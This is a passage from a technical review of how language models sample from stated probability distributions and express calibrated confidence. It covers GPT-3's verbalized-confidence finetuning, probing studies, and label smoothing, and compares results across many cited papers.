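Changing the temperature can't fix this, because it never reorders the outcomes. GPT-4o had the order right, but the gap between its scores was far too large. On some targets its top two scores differed by more than 14, while a 70/30 split corresponds to a difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Reducing the difference to 0.85 would take a temperature of nearly 17, and the service allowed at most 2.

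For five of six types of distribution, the small model correctly named the type and its parameters for 90% to 100% of the targets. But when Arabi and colleagues asked it to write out the probabilities of the outcomes for less familiar distributions, its lists were as inaccurate as its samples. Being able to name a distribution therefore doesn't imply being able to work out its probabilities. The sharp divide between describing and sampling in GPT-4o doesn't apply to every model.

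Supplying a model with random numbers helps to separate the two abilities. Gu and colleagues found that strong Gemini models could turn a supplied random number into a sample from a requested distribution, at least when the conversion was simple. Without such a number they failed, even in a task where being predictable was an obvious disadvantage. In that task, three Gemini models were told to choose which of four servers to inspect, picking each equally often. An attacker who always targeted the server a model inspected least would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choices had been uniformly random.

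Xiao and colleagues used outside randomness differently, by adapting the classical method of rejection sampling. A computer flips a fair coin to propose a 0 or a 1, and the model accepts or rejects it. To produce a 1 in 30% of cases, the model should accept every proposed 0 and about 43% of the proposed 1s, because 0.43 / (1 + 0.43) ≈ 0.3. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, this method cut the average TV distance over 101 coin biases from 0.25 to 0.06. The model still had to make a random choice, but the proposals supplied much of the randomness.

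Wording also affected the error. Stating the probabilities of both 0 and 1, instead of only the probability of 1, halved the same model's error to 0.12. The best wording differed between models. Longer reasoning before the answer did not consistently help.

On broader benchmarks, the larger post-trained models of early and mid-2026 still had difficulty sampling. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) drew 1,000 samples from each of 15 distributions with 11 models, including GPT-5.2. When each sample came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models failed a statistical test on every distribution. Asking for all 1,000 in one reply helped a little, and the best model passed on 40% of the distributions.

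*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) used smaller samples of 100 and a more lenient test. Some of its 448 problems only describe a situation, such as an inspection of six machine parts with different failure rates, so the model has to work out the distribution first. GPT-5.4 passed 15% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, while Qwen3.5 2B, a far smaller model, passed 18%. A low score can reflect poor understanding of the situation or poor sampling, but the ranking suggests that general ability isn't enough to do well.

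### Training a model to sample

Reinforcement learning usually rewards each reply separately, which doesn't suit the task of drawing from a distribution. If a coin has a nonzero chance of heads, a single reply of "heads" can't be wrong, and the model only makes a mistake if it gives that reply too often across many flips.

Arabi and colleagues therefore sampled 64 replies to each prompt and based each reply's reward on the others:

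reward = 2 × (target probability of the outcome − share of the other replies with that outcome)

Suppose a coin should land on heads with probability 0.005, but 44 of the 64 replies are heads. For each heads reply, 43 of the other 63 are heads, so its reward is 2 × (0.005 − 0.683) ≈ −1.36. For each tails reply, 19 of the other 63 are tails, so its reward is 2 × (0.995 − 0.302) ≈ 1.39. Training therefore makes tails more likely until the frequencies are about right. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, so the model would learn nothing if every reply in the group got the same score.

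Training lowered the small model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which was still about eight times what it should have been. The TV distance fell from 0.673 to 0.036. TV distance measures absolute error, so it can be small even when a model's probability for a rare event is wrong by a large factor.

The table shows how far the improvement carried over to other distributions. The numbers are median TV distances after subtracting the distance a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. The first two rows leave out Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes.

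| Test distributions | Before training | After training | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those used in training | 0.477 | 0.101 | 79% |
| Same types, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 | 67% |
| New types | 0.589 | 0.376 | 36% |

The model learned something general, but most of its error on new types of distribution remained. Its scores on a knowledge exam and a test of instruction-following barely changed. Supervised finetuning on the exact target probabilities worked even better for new parameters, with an error of 0.094, but it lowered the exam score by 10 percentage points and the instruction-following score by 23.

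Arabi and colleagues also trained the model on questions about coloured balls in an urn and national opinion surveys, with the probabilities stated in the prompt. This removed 61% to 72% of its error on a new task about book preferences, and 56% to 69% on versions of the urn and survey questions that left out the probabilities, so the benefit wasn't limited to copying numbers from the prompt. The training lowered the exam score by about 2 points.

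Baldelli and colleagues had more success with supervised finetuning. They finetuned 12 post-trained models on 24 types of distribution and tested them on 12 others. One of the test distributions had four separate peaks, although no training distribution had more than one peak inside its range. One version of the training gave the model the correct probability of every possible next token, and the other used many random draws as examples. Both typically cut the error on new types of distribution to between a quarter and a half of its original size, where the error is how far the samples would have to move to match the target.

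The training also affected requests with no stated distribution, such as naming a random city, but the benefit depended on the model. With the first method, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3 14B but fell from 36% to 19% for Llama 3.2 3B. The clearest drawback was that many of the models became less accurate on school maths problems. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short, direct answers may have discouraged step-by-step reasoning.

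Both studies show that further training can partly repair poor sampling. Because they started from post-trained models, they don't show whether a base model that samples well would keep that ability through ordinary post-training.

### Why good sampling isn't calibrated confidence

A model could sample perfectly from every distribution stated in a prompt and still give 95% confidence to exam answers that are right only 70% of the time. To sample accurately, it has to follow a random process that the prompt fully specifies, while its confidence in an exam answer describes its uncertainty about a fact.

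Good calibration can make a base model a worse random number generator. Ansari cites surveys in which 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit from 0 to 9. If people's answers in the training text have the same bias, the model minimises its loss by giving 7 a probability of about 28% after a similar question. That probability is calibrated to what people write, but a fair random number generator would choose 7 only 10% of the time.

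In practice, a model can also be well calibrated without drawing uniformly. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3 8B was very well calibrated on competition maths, but in Ansari's test it was the second least uniform of the 15 base models and preferred the number 17.

Supervised finetuning may also affect calibration and sampling differently. In the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, the model stayed well calibrated after supervised finetuning but became miscalibrated after DPO. In OLMo-2, sampling had already become worse after supervised finetuning. The models and their finetuning data differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

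Arabi and colleagues and Baldelli and colleagues checked whether their models still answered exam questions correctly, but not whether confidence matched accuracy, so neither study shows whether better sampling makes confidence more reliable. A direct experiment would train several base models to sample and then measure the calibration of their answers to ordinary questions. It would also need to measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sampling training tends to spread probability over more outcomes, which could reduce overconfidence on every question without improving discrimination.

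## Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

In 2022, Lin and colleagues finetuned GPT-3, a base model, to state how likely its answers were to be right. They wanted its stated confidence to reflect its own accuracy instead of what people usually write. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths differed so much from a person's. It did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on questions such as 2 × 3 × 7, so it couldn't get its confidence right just by copying people.

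### Labels from GPT-3's own accuracy

The researchers wrote CalibratedMath, a set of questions covering 21 tasks. They split the tasks into 196 subtasks, mainly by number of digits and number format ("1000" or "1,000").

| Question set | Tasks | Subtasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | What is 109 − 3? |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | What is the remainder when 515 is divided by 8? |
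| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100 |

In the main experiment, all the training examples came from Add-subtract. The researchers drew 100 questions from each subtask, took GPT-3's most probable answer to each one, and used the percentage of correct answers as the label for the whole subtask. If GPT-3 got 61 of the 100 questions right, they labeled all 100 answers "Confidence: 61%", including the 39 wrong ones. In another version, they replaced the percentage with one of five words, each covering a range of 20 percentage points.

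Each label gives GPT-3's accuracy on a type of question, not whether an individual answer is right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 usually fails at multiplying two-digit numbers. If GPT-3 gets one of two questions in a subtask right, both answers are labeled 50%. A model that gave 100% to the right answer and 0% to the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score, but training would push both towards 50%. Something similar happened after about 2,700 examples. The model kept fitting the labels more closely, but its Brier score on the training questions stopped improving, so the researchers ended training there.

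Every comparison used the answers that GPT-3 had given before finetuning. Differences in the scores therefore reflect differences in confidence, not in arithmetic.

### Results on unfamiliar questions

Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with the original GPT-3's answer probability and with a constant guess, set to the value that scored best on the training questions. They also finetuned a copy of GPT-3 to write "True" or "False" after an answer, using labels for whether each individual answer was right, and took the probability of "True" as its confidence. The last two rows of the table are comparisons relevant to how GPT-3 learned the task.

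| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, finetuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated word, finetuned | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Answer probability, not finetuned | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", finetuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
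| Constant guess | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |
| Simple difficulty rules | 0.297 | 0.312 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 0.312 | 0.301 | 0.140 | 0.142 |

The original paper reports these results in two tables, which give different Brier scores for the finetuned model on Multi-answer. The score is 0.220 in the comparison with answer probabilities and 0.290 in the comparison with difficulty rules and the probe. An appendix shows that the first score is for confidence stated as percentages and the second is for confidence stated in words. The choice of format affects the conclusions, since on Multiply-divide the linear probe did worse than stated words but better than stated percentages.

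Stated percentages did clearly best on Multi-answer, but part of their lead over answer probabilities comes from the type of question. When asked for a prime below 100, GPT-3 can split its probability among 25 correct answers, so the probability of any one answer is low even if the model almost never makes a mistake. On Multiply-divide questions, which have a single right answer, GPT-3's answer probability before finetuning had the lowest Brier score in the table, and stated percentages scored slightly worse than the constant guess.

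The constant guess also reveals how much the difficulty changed between the sets. Its calibration error is the gap between GPT-3's accuracy on the training questions and on the test questions. Its Brier score is that gap squared plus a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy on the test set. For Multi-answer,

a(1 − a) = 0.341 − 0.311² ≈ 0.244

which fits an accuracy of about 57%. The same calculation gives about 18% for Multiply-divide and 26% for the training questions. On average, Multi-answer was therefore much easier for GPT-3 than the training questions, and the finetuned model was underconfident on it. A program that always answered 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25 on Multi-answer, and stated percentages were the only method in the table to beat it.

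That success depended on the training set. When Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide instead, the Brier score of stated percentages on Multi-answer rose to 0.363, much worse than always answering 50%. GPT-3 was so weak at multiplication and division that labels above 50% rarely appeared in the training data, although confidence above 50% was appropriate for most Multi-answer tasks. On Add-subtract, the stated percentages scored 0.170, and the original model's answer probability again scored slightly better, at 0.155.

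### The argument that the signal already existed

The finetuned model could give useful confidence percentages for its answers to questions about primes and square numbers, which never appeared in its finetuning examples. Lin and colleagues tentatively suggest that GPT-3 already represented something related to its uncertainty, and that finetuning taught it to express this in words.

GPT-3 needed very few examples to improve its calibration. Without finetuning it, the researchers put up to 50 labelled Add-subtract answers in the prompt and asked for its confidence in a new answer. Its calibration began to improve at 25 examples and was close to the finetuned model's at 50. Fifty examples can cover fewer than half of the training subtasks, so it would be hard for the model to learn an entirely new way of judging answers from them.

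But 50 examples may be enough to convey a simple pattern, such as lower percentages for longer numbers. The researchers also calculated confidence differently in this test, by averaging GPT-3's five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by probability. This can produce sensible intermediate values even when the single percentage the model would write is poor. For the finetuned model, averaging cut the calibration error on Multi-answer from 0.164 to 0.146, and Lin and colleagues note that it makes more difference when there are few examples.

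A handful of examples doesn't reliably help newer models. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three examples made the stated confidence of the post-trained Qwen3 8B worse on trivia, raising its Brier score from 0.246 to 0.272. A probe on the same model scored 0.116, so the model contained much better information than its written percentages showed. This doesn't conflict with the GPT-3 results, because GPT-3 started to improve only at 25 examples.

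To test whether GPT-3 had only learned simple rules about difficulty, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The regression did worse than GPT-3's confidence stated in words on both test sets, but on Multi-answer the Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.297 for the regression and 0.290 for the words. The regression was also trained only on addition and subtraction, so it couldn't learn how hard multiplication is. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text and may have learned much more about which questions are difficult, so beating the regression doesn't show that it could detect its own mistakes.

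The researchers also argue that GPT-3 wasn't just reporting its answer probabilities. Its stated confidence did better than its answer probabilities on Multi-answer, and the errors of the two correlated only moderately across the Multiply-divide subtasks. However, the training labels were averages for whole subtasks, so even a model that relied heavily on its answer probabilities would have learned to smooth them out, which would weaken the correlation.

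The most direct evidence comes from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text. Lin and colleagues embedded each question together with GPT-3's answer and trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer was right. On Multiply-divide, the probe's Brier score was 0.140, against 0.153 for a constant guess. Giving every answer an 18% chance of being right, the true average, would have scored about 0.146, so the probe separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly. On Multi-answer, the probe did worse than always predicting 50%.

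Another problem is that the embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had finetuned to give similar texts similar embeddings, not from the base model. Lin and colleagues expected similar results from the original GPT-3 but didn't test this. The finetuning could have made the question type easier to read from the embedding, and question type already predicts a lot about whether GPT-3 answers correctly.

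### Probing other models for correctness

Later work ran the missing test on true base models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) sampled 50 answers to each question from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. It then trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The prompt didn't mention confidence. The probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy, and the best probe explained 55% of the variation on test questions. This is much better evidence than GPT-3's embeddings provide that a base model contains information about its chances of success.

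That information could still describe the question rather than the model. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) studied three base models and their post-trained versions. They trained some classifiers to predict correctness from the internal activations of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and others to predict it from general-purpose sentence embeddings produced by separate models. Both kinds of classifier performed about equally well. The embedding models had no part in answering the questions, so this result weakens the inference Lin and colleagues drew from embeddings.

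Kapoor and colleagues also finetuned post-trained models on examples with the real answers replaced by wrong ones but the original labels kept, so the models could learn only from the questions. These models still predicted correctness about as well as the classifiers on internal activations, but much worse than models finetuned on the real answers. The difficulty of the question therefore explained a large part of the performance, and examining the answer improved it further.

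Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about its correctness that another model's activations lack. They used post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For most models and tasks, probes on another model's activations predicted a model's correctness about as well as probes on its own. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe that predicts one model's correctness will usually predict the other's too.

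The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had a small advantage on factual questions but none in mathematics. This complicates the argument about GPT-3, because CalibratedMath consists entirely of arithmetic. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) provides similar evidence from post-trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For these models, a predictor trained on many models' answers judged database queries better than one specific to the model.

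An estimate of a question's difficulty can be well calibrated and useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. But Lin and colleagues made the stronger claim that GPT-3 was expressing its own uncertainty, and probes that work equally well on a different model don't support that.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models, including two base models, to predict the probability they would give the correct option of a multiple-choice question. The training transferred to topics it had not covered, where the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Some of the rise may come from a change of method, because the models wrote their confidence as a percentage before training and gave it through an added output layer afterwards.

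The researchers compared the trained confidence with the model's consistency, which measures how concentrated its probability is on a few options:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all the options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88, but if the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy by this study's definition is 0.01.

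When the post-trained Qwen3.5 9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, even for questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer. In arithmetic, where the training and test tasks were more alike, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across the models, consistency began to influence the predictions early in training, and this influence carried over to other datasets. The models learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions like those in training.

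GPT-3 may have learned something similar, in which case its confidence would be least reliable when it was consistently wrong. But consistency can't explain everything, because GPT-3's stated percentages were much better than its answer probabilities even on Multi-answer, where it could spread its probability over many correct answers.

### Having a signal without understanding the scale

To state its confidence well, a model must detect some sign of whether it is right and express that sign as a number or word with the correct meaning. The GPT-3 experiment offers some evidence that the model can detect such a sign, but very little that it can express it correctly.

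Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to express its confidence using the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". They had first tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", but the names worked very slightly better. GPT-3 therefore didn't need to know that "high" means more than "low", because it could learn five arbitrary labels, much as an ordinary classifier does. Thousands of examples can teach a model almost any set of labels, so this doesn't prove that GPT-3 misunderstood the real words. But it does mean that good scores on this task are no evidence that GPT-3 understood probability words before finetuning.

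Lin and colleagues suspected that the finetuned model would write a percentage, such as 96%, only if that exact figure had appeared in training. A model that treated percentages as points on a scale should be able to write 72% after seeing 71% and 73%. When every prompt contained the same labelled examples, GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence from the last one, so the researchers had to draw new examples for each question. The suspected limitation and the copying both fit the coin-flip experiments, in which a percentage stated in the prompt had little effect on base models.

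Miao and Ungar found a similar separation inside the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. They trained one probe to predict the model's accuracy and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, was below 0.04 in every layer. The model's activations thus contained information about its accuracy that its stated confidence mostly didn't reflect.

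The relationship depended on the method and the prompt. Miao and Ungar also measured each direction by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values. With this method, the similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence rose to 0.26 in one layer when the model only had to rate its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem in the same reply. The two directions are therefore not simply unrelated, but neither method found a close match between them.

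The researchers could also change the stated confidence by adding a vector to the activations. On maths problems, this lowered the average confidence of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 45% to 18% or raised it to 86%. Using the probe's estimate of accuracy to set the size of the change improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This supports part of Lin and colleagues' explanation, because the improvement came from connecting existing information to the stated number, without finetuning the model. But the probe and the steering required training data, so the base model didn't make the connection by itself.

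It is harder to establish where a stated percentage comes from. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) estimated which training documents most affected the stated confidence of post-trained OLMo and Llama models. For each answer, they compared ten documents that resembled the question and answer with ten that resembled the request for a confidence. The documents about the question had more influence in about 44% of the comparisons for OLMo2 13B and 59% for OLMo2 7B. The larger model seems to have relied more on general examples of how people write about confidence. The evidence is indirect, because influence estimates are noisy and the search considered only documents with similar wording.

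Supervised training can separate the signal from the scale more cleanly. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, finetuned two post-trained models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They sampled several answers to each question and calculated the share that agreed with the most common one. As the label, they used how often answers with that share were right. If answers with 90% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the model learned to write about 60%.

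When the researchers skipped the lookup and used the raw share as the label, GPT-4.1-mini ranked right answers above wrong ones just as well, but its calibration error was 0.27 higher on average. The ranking therefore came from agreement among answers, while the model learned from the graded answers which number to attach to each level of agreement.

GPT-4.1-mini, a much newer model, also tended to repeat the confidence values it was trained on. When trained on a limited set of labels, it stated only 12 different values on trivia questions. After the researchers added a little random noise to the labels, it stated 81. Calibration and discrimination hardly changed, so a model can do well on both measures while stating only a few values.

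### Supervised training with better labels

Steyvers and colleagues' main results, like Lin and colleagues', showed the largest gains on familiar material. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on a mixture of the first three datasets.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (expert-level exam) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
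| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

On TruthfulQA, the model became better at ranking its answers but worse calibrated. It had learned a useful signal, but the confidence levels it learned on the training questions didn't fit these ones. GPT-3 had the same problem going from hard sums to the easier Multi-answer questions.

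The training didn't reliably transfer to a different way of expressing confidence either. A model trained to rate single answers got no better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on such comparisons didn't improve its ratings. If finetuning gave a model access to one general sense of uncertainty, improvement in one task should help with the other. Training on both tasks together improved both models' ratings on new subjects. On comparisons, it helped GPT-4.1-mini but made Llama slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

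Newer methods also avoid giving a whole subtask the same label. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), the labels come from the accuracy of the model's own sampled replies, and training applies only to the confidence tokens, leaving the reasoning and the answer unsupervised. *ConfTuner* (2025) removes the need to estimate accuracy at all. It takes the model's probability for every possible confidence value c and calculates

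loss = Σ p(c) × (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For answers that are right two-thirds of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on 67%. Lin and colleagues had thought that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled than their own method, but supervised training can use such a rule too.

### No controlled test of prior knowledge

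Lin and colleagues suggested trying models that have a better grasp of probability before finetuning, but this idea remains largely untested. No published experiment appears to have varied that grasp while holding constant the model's other abilities, the finetuning and the test. An experiment could take copies of a single base model, train some of them further on text that uses probabilities correctly and the rest on other text, and then finetune all of them to state their confidence.

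Comparing existing models is a poor substitute because they differ in many other ways. Lin and colleagues tried GPT-J and a 7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, but both were so bad at arithmetic that they would have been reasonably well calibrated if they had always stated 0% confidence. A low calibration error would therefore have been evidence only of their poor arithmetic.

*Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) provides the closest comparison of different starting points. The researchers used base and post-trained versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 in two sizes. Each model estimated the probability that its own answers were true, and the researchers converted these probabilities into phrases such as "highly unlikely", using a survey of how people interpret them. They then finetuned each model to add the phrases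 to its answers. The base models were better calibrated at the start, but after finetuning both kinds were well calibrated on trivia.

This shows that a poorly calibrated starting point needn't prevent good calibration later. But Chaudhry and colleagues had used up to 2,000 graded questions to correct each model's probabilities before creating the training labels. The correction removed much of the difference in calibration that would have made the comparison informative. It also matched the signal to the scale, so the models didn't have to. The two kinds of model also differed in all their post-training, not just in their grasp of probability.

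Kapoor and colleagues also gave the base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B the same kind of finetuning, with no programming questions, and then tested them on 62 programming problems. The base model's calibration error fell from 0.70 to 0.21, while the post-trained model's rose slightly, from 0.53 to 0.56. With so few problems and only one pair of models, the difference could have almost any cause.

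Their training results are another hint that the original model matters. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions reduced the average calibration error over six models from 0.30 to 0.11, while AUROC rose only from 0.70 to 0.72. Staying closer to the original predictions evidently helped, but perhaps only by preventing overfitting.

Two recent methods can deliberately change a model's starting point, but neither isolates its grasp of probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) changes the confidence values that a model states before reinforcement learning. It uses labels based on whether the model's answers are right, so the model learns about its own accuracy as well as how to use the confidence scale. Baldelli and colleagues came closer with their sampling training, which taught the models nothing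 about their own accuracy, but they applied it only to post-trained models.

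## How supervised finetuning on known and new facts changes calibration

Most supervised finetuning data contains no statements about confidence, so any change in calibration is a side effect. The size of this effect depends partly on whether the model could already answer the training questions.

### Training on questions the model can already answer

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted training questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. A question counted as known if the model's most probable answer was right with all ten prompts. It counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even when the researchers sampled less probable ones. They left out all other questions.

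Wang and colleagues built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The first contained only unknown questions, and each later set replaced another fifth of them with known ones. Accuracy after finetuning showed no clear trend across the six sets, but calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, starting with the first fifth. They found the same pattern with Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and with open-ended medical questions.

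When the training set contained only known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. With only unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained on known items had an average confidence above 85% for both right and wrong answers. After 600 steps, it had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown items. Training on known questions led to worse discrimination as well as worse calibration, and lowering every confidence by the same rule wouldn't fix the discrimination.

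"Unknown" is a slightly misleading label for the multiple-choice questions. A model guessing among four options would sometimes pick the right one, so the model probably chose a wrong answer consistently on many of the unknown questions. Training on them therefore probably corrected mistakes as well as filling gaps.

All the starting models had already been post-trained, although the paper often gives only the family name, such as "Llama3-8B". They may have been overconfident before this finetuning, and the experiments don't show how finetuning on known facts affects a base model's calibration.

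The experiments also don't test whether the model understood probability before finetuning. Sorting the questions identifies which facts a model knows, but it doesn't measure whether the model's confidence is accurate. The experiments varied the training questions and kept the starting model fixed, so they don't show that a more knowledgeable model would end up worse calibrated.

### Deleting known questions or softening their targets

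Wang and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence by deleting known questions from the training set, but this didn't reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Deletion also shrinks the training set, whereas the six mixtures were all the same size, which may explain part of the difference in results.

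Their alternative, CogCalib, keeps every question but discourages high confidence on the known ones:

loss = −ln p + α × penalty, if −ln p is below a threshold

loss = −ln p, otherwise

Here p is the probability the model gives to the reference answer, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Sampling many answers to every question during training would be too slow, so the method counts a question as known if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. It regularly resets the threshold to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones on a sample of training questions. This sorted multiple-choice questions with about 99% accuracy and open-ended ones with about 84%. Questions the model learns during finetuning also count as known, so the penalty isn't limited to what the model knew beforehand.

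The researchers tried three penalties. One is based on label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% for the reference answer with a slightly lower one. The table compares this penalty with standard finetuning, with and without a temperature correction afterwards, for Llama 3 8B. WinoGrande asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

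| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy, standard | ECE, standard | ECE, temperature | Accuracy, CogCalib | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 78.0% | 0.205 | 0.154 | 80.1% | 0.089 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4% | 0.165 | 0.123 | 81.6% | 0.048 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.115 | 84.5% | 0.041 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 0.112 | 0.099 | 85.6% | 0.025 |
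| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 0.095 | 0.077 | 90.2% | 0.020 |

Wang and colleagues report that CogCalib cut calibration error for Llama 3 8B by an average of 57% compared with standard finetuning. Accuracy fell when they applied the penalty to all questions, or to a random selection the same size as the set of known questions. The benefit therefore came partly from not applying the penalty to unknown questions.

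CogCalib also improved calibration on new subjects. After finetuning on OpenBookQA, the calibration error on psychology questions from MMLU was 0.234 with standard training and 0.095 to 0.148 with the three versions of CogCalib. The paper reports similar gains for Mistral 7B, but the table for that model repeats the Llama 2 13B figures exactly, so those figures add no evidence.

A temperature chosen to calibrate a model on one task can worsen its calibration on another. For a model finetuned on HotpotQA, a set of open-ended questions, the best temperature for HotpotQA raised the calibration error on OpenBookQA from 0.127 to 0.407. Kadavath and colleagues had found that a single temperature worked on three evaluations of their preference-trained models, but that doesn't hold in general.

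### Label smoothing when finetuning base models

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, started from base models instead. They first compared released models before and after instruction tuning and found that the tuned versions were visibly overconfident on MMLU. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-trained models were worse calibrated than base models with or without the chat template, so the template doesn't explain the difference. But developers often add preference training to the models they release, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of supervised finetuning.

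Huang and colleagues therefore also finetuned base models themselves, on three collections of instructions and replies. They did this with and without label smoothing, which spreads a share β of each target evenly over all K possible tokens:

target for the reference token = 1 − β + β/K

target for every other token = β/K

With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the target probability for the reference token is almost exactly 90%. If the model gives it 99%, training now lowers that probability instead of pushing it towards 100%. The table shows the calibration error on MMLU without smoothing, then with it.

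| Finetuning data | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.113 / 0.073 | 0.134 / 0.094 | 0.343 / 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.050 / 0.012 | 0.096 / 0.028 | 0.341 / 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.038 / 0.016 | 0.071 / 0.014 | 0.353 / 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered calibration error in all nine cases and changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Without smoothing, Llama 3 8B's calibration error was three times as high after training on Alpaca as after training on OpenHermes, although its accuracy was nearly the same (64% and 65%).

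Smoothing helps when finetuning would otherwise make a model overconfident, but helps little otherwise, because it doesn't teach the model how likely it is to be right. If one token is certain to come next, a model that perfectly fits the smoothed targets gives it a probability of only 90%, which is underconfident.

Label smoothing helped the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 much less than the 8-billion-parameter version. Huang and colleagues prove that a model with small internal vectors and a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability as sharply, which leaves less overconfidence to correct. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this account well, because smoothing helped it the most even though it is small and has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They attribute this to a cap that Gemma 2 places on its scores before the softmax, though one would expect a cap to limit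 confidence rather than increase it.

### Why the log loss didn't prevent overconfidence

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory that training with log loss favours calibration applies only to the kind of data a model trained on, and only if no simple adjustment would lower the model's loss on new examples of that kind. Finetuning can break these conditions in several ways, which may explain why the findings above seem to conflict with the theory and with the Mistral model that stayed well calibrated after supervised finetuning.

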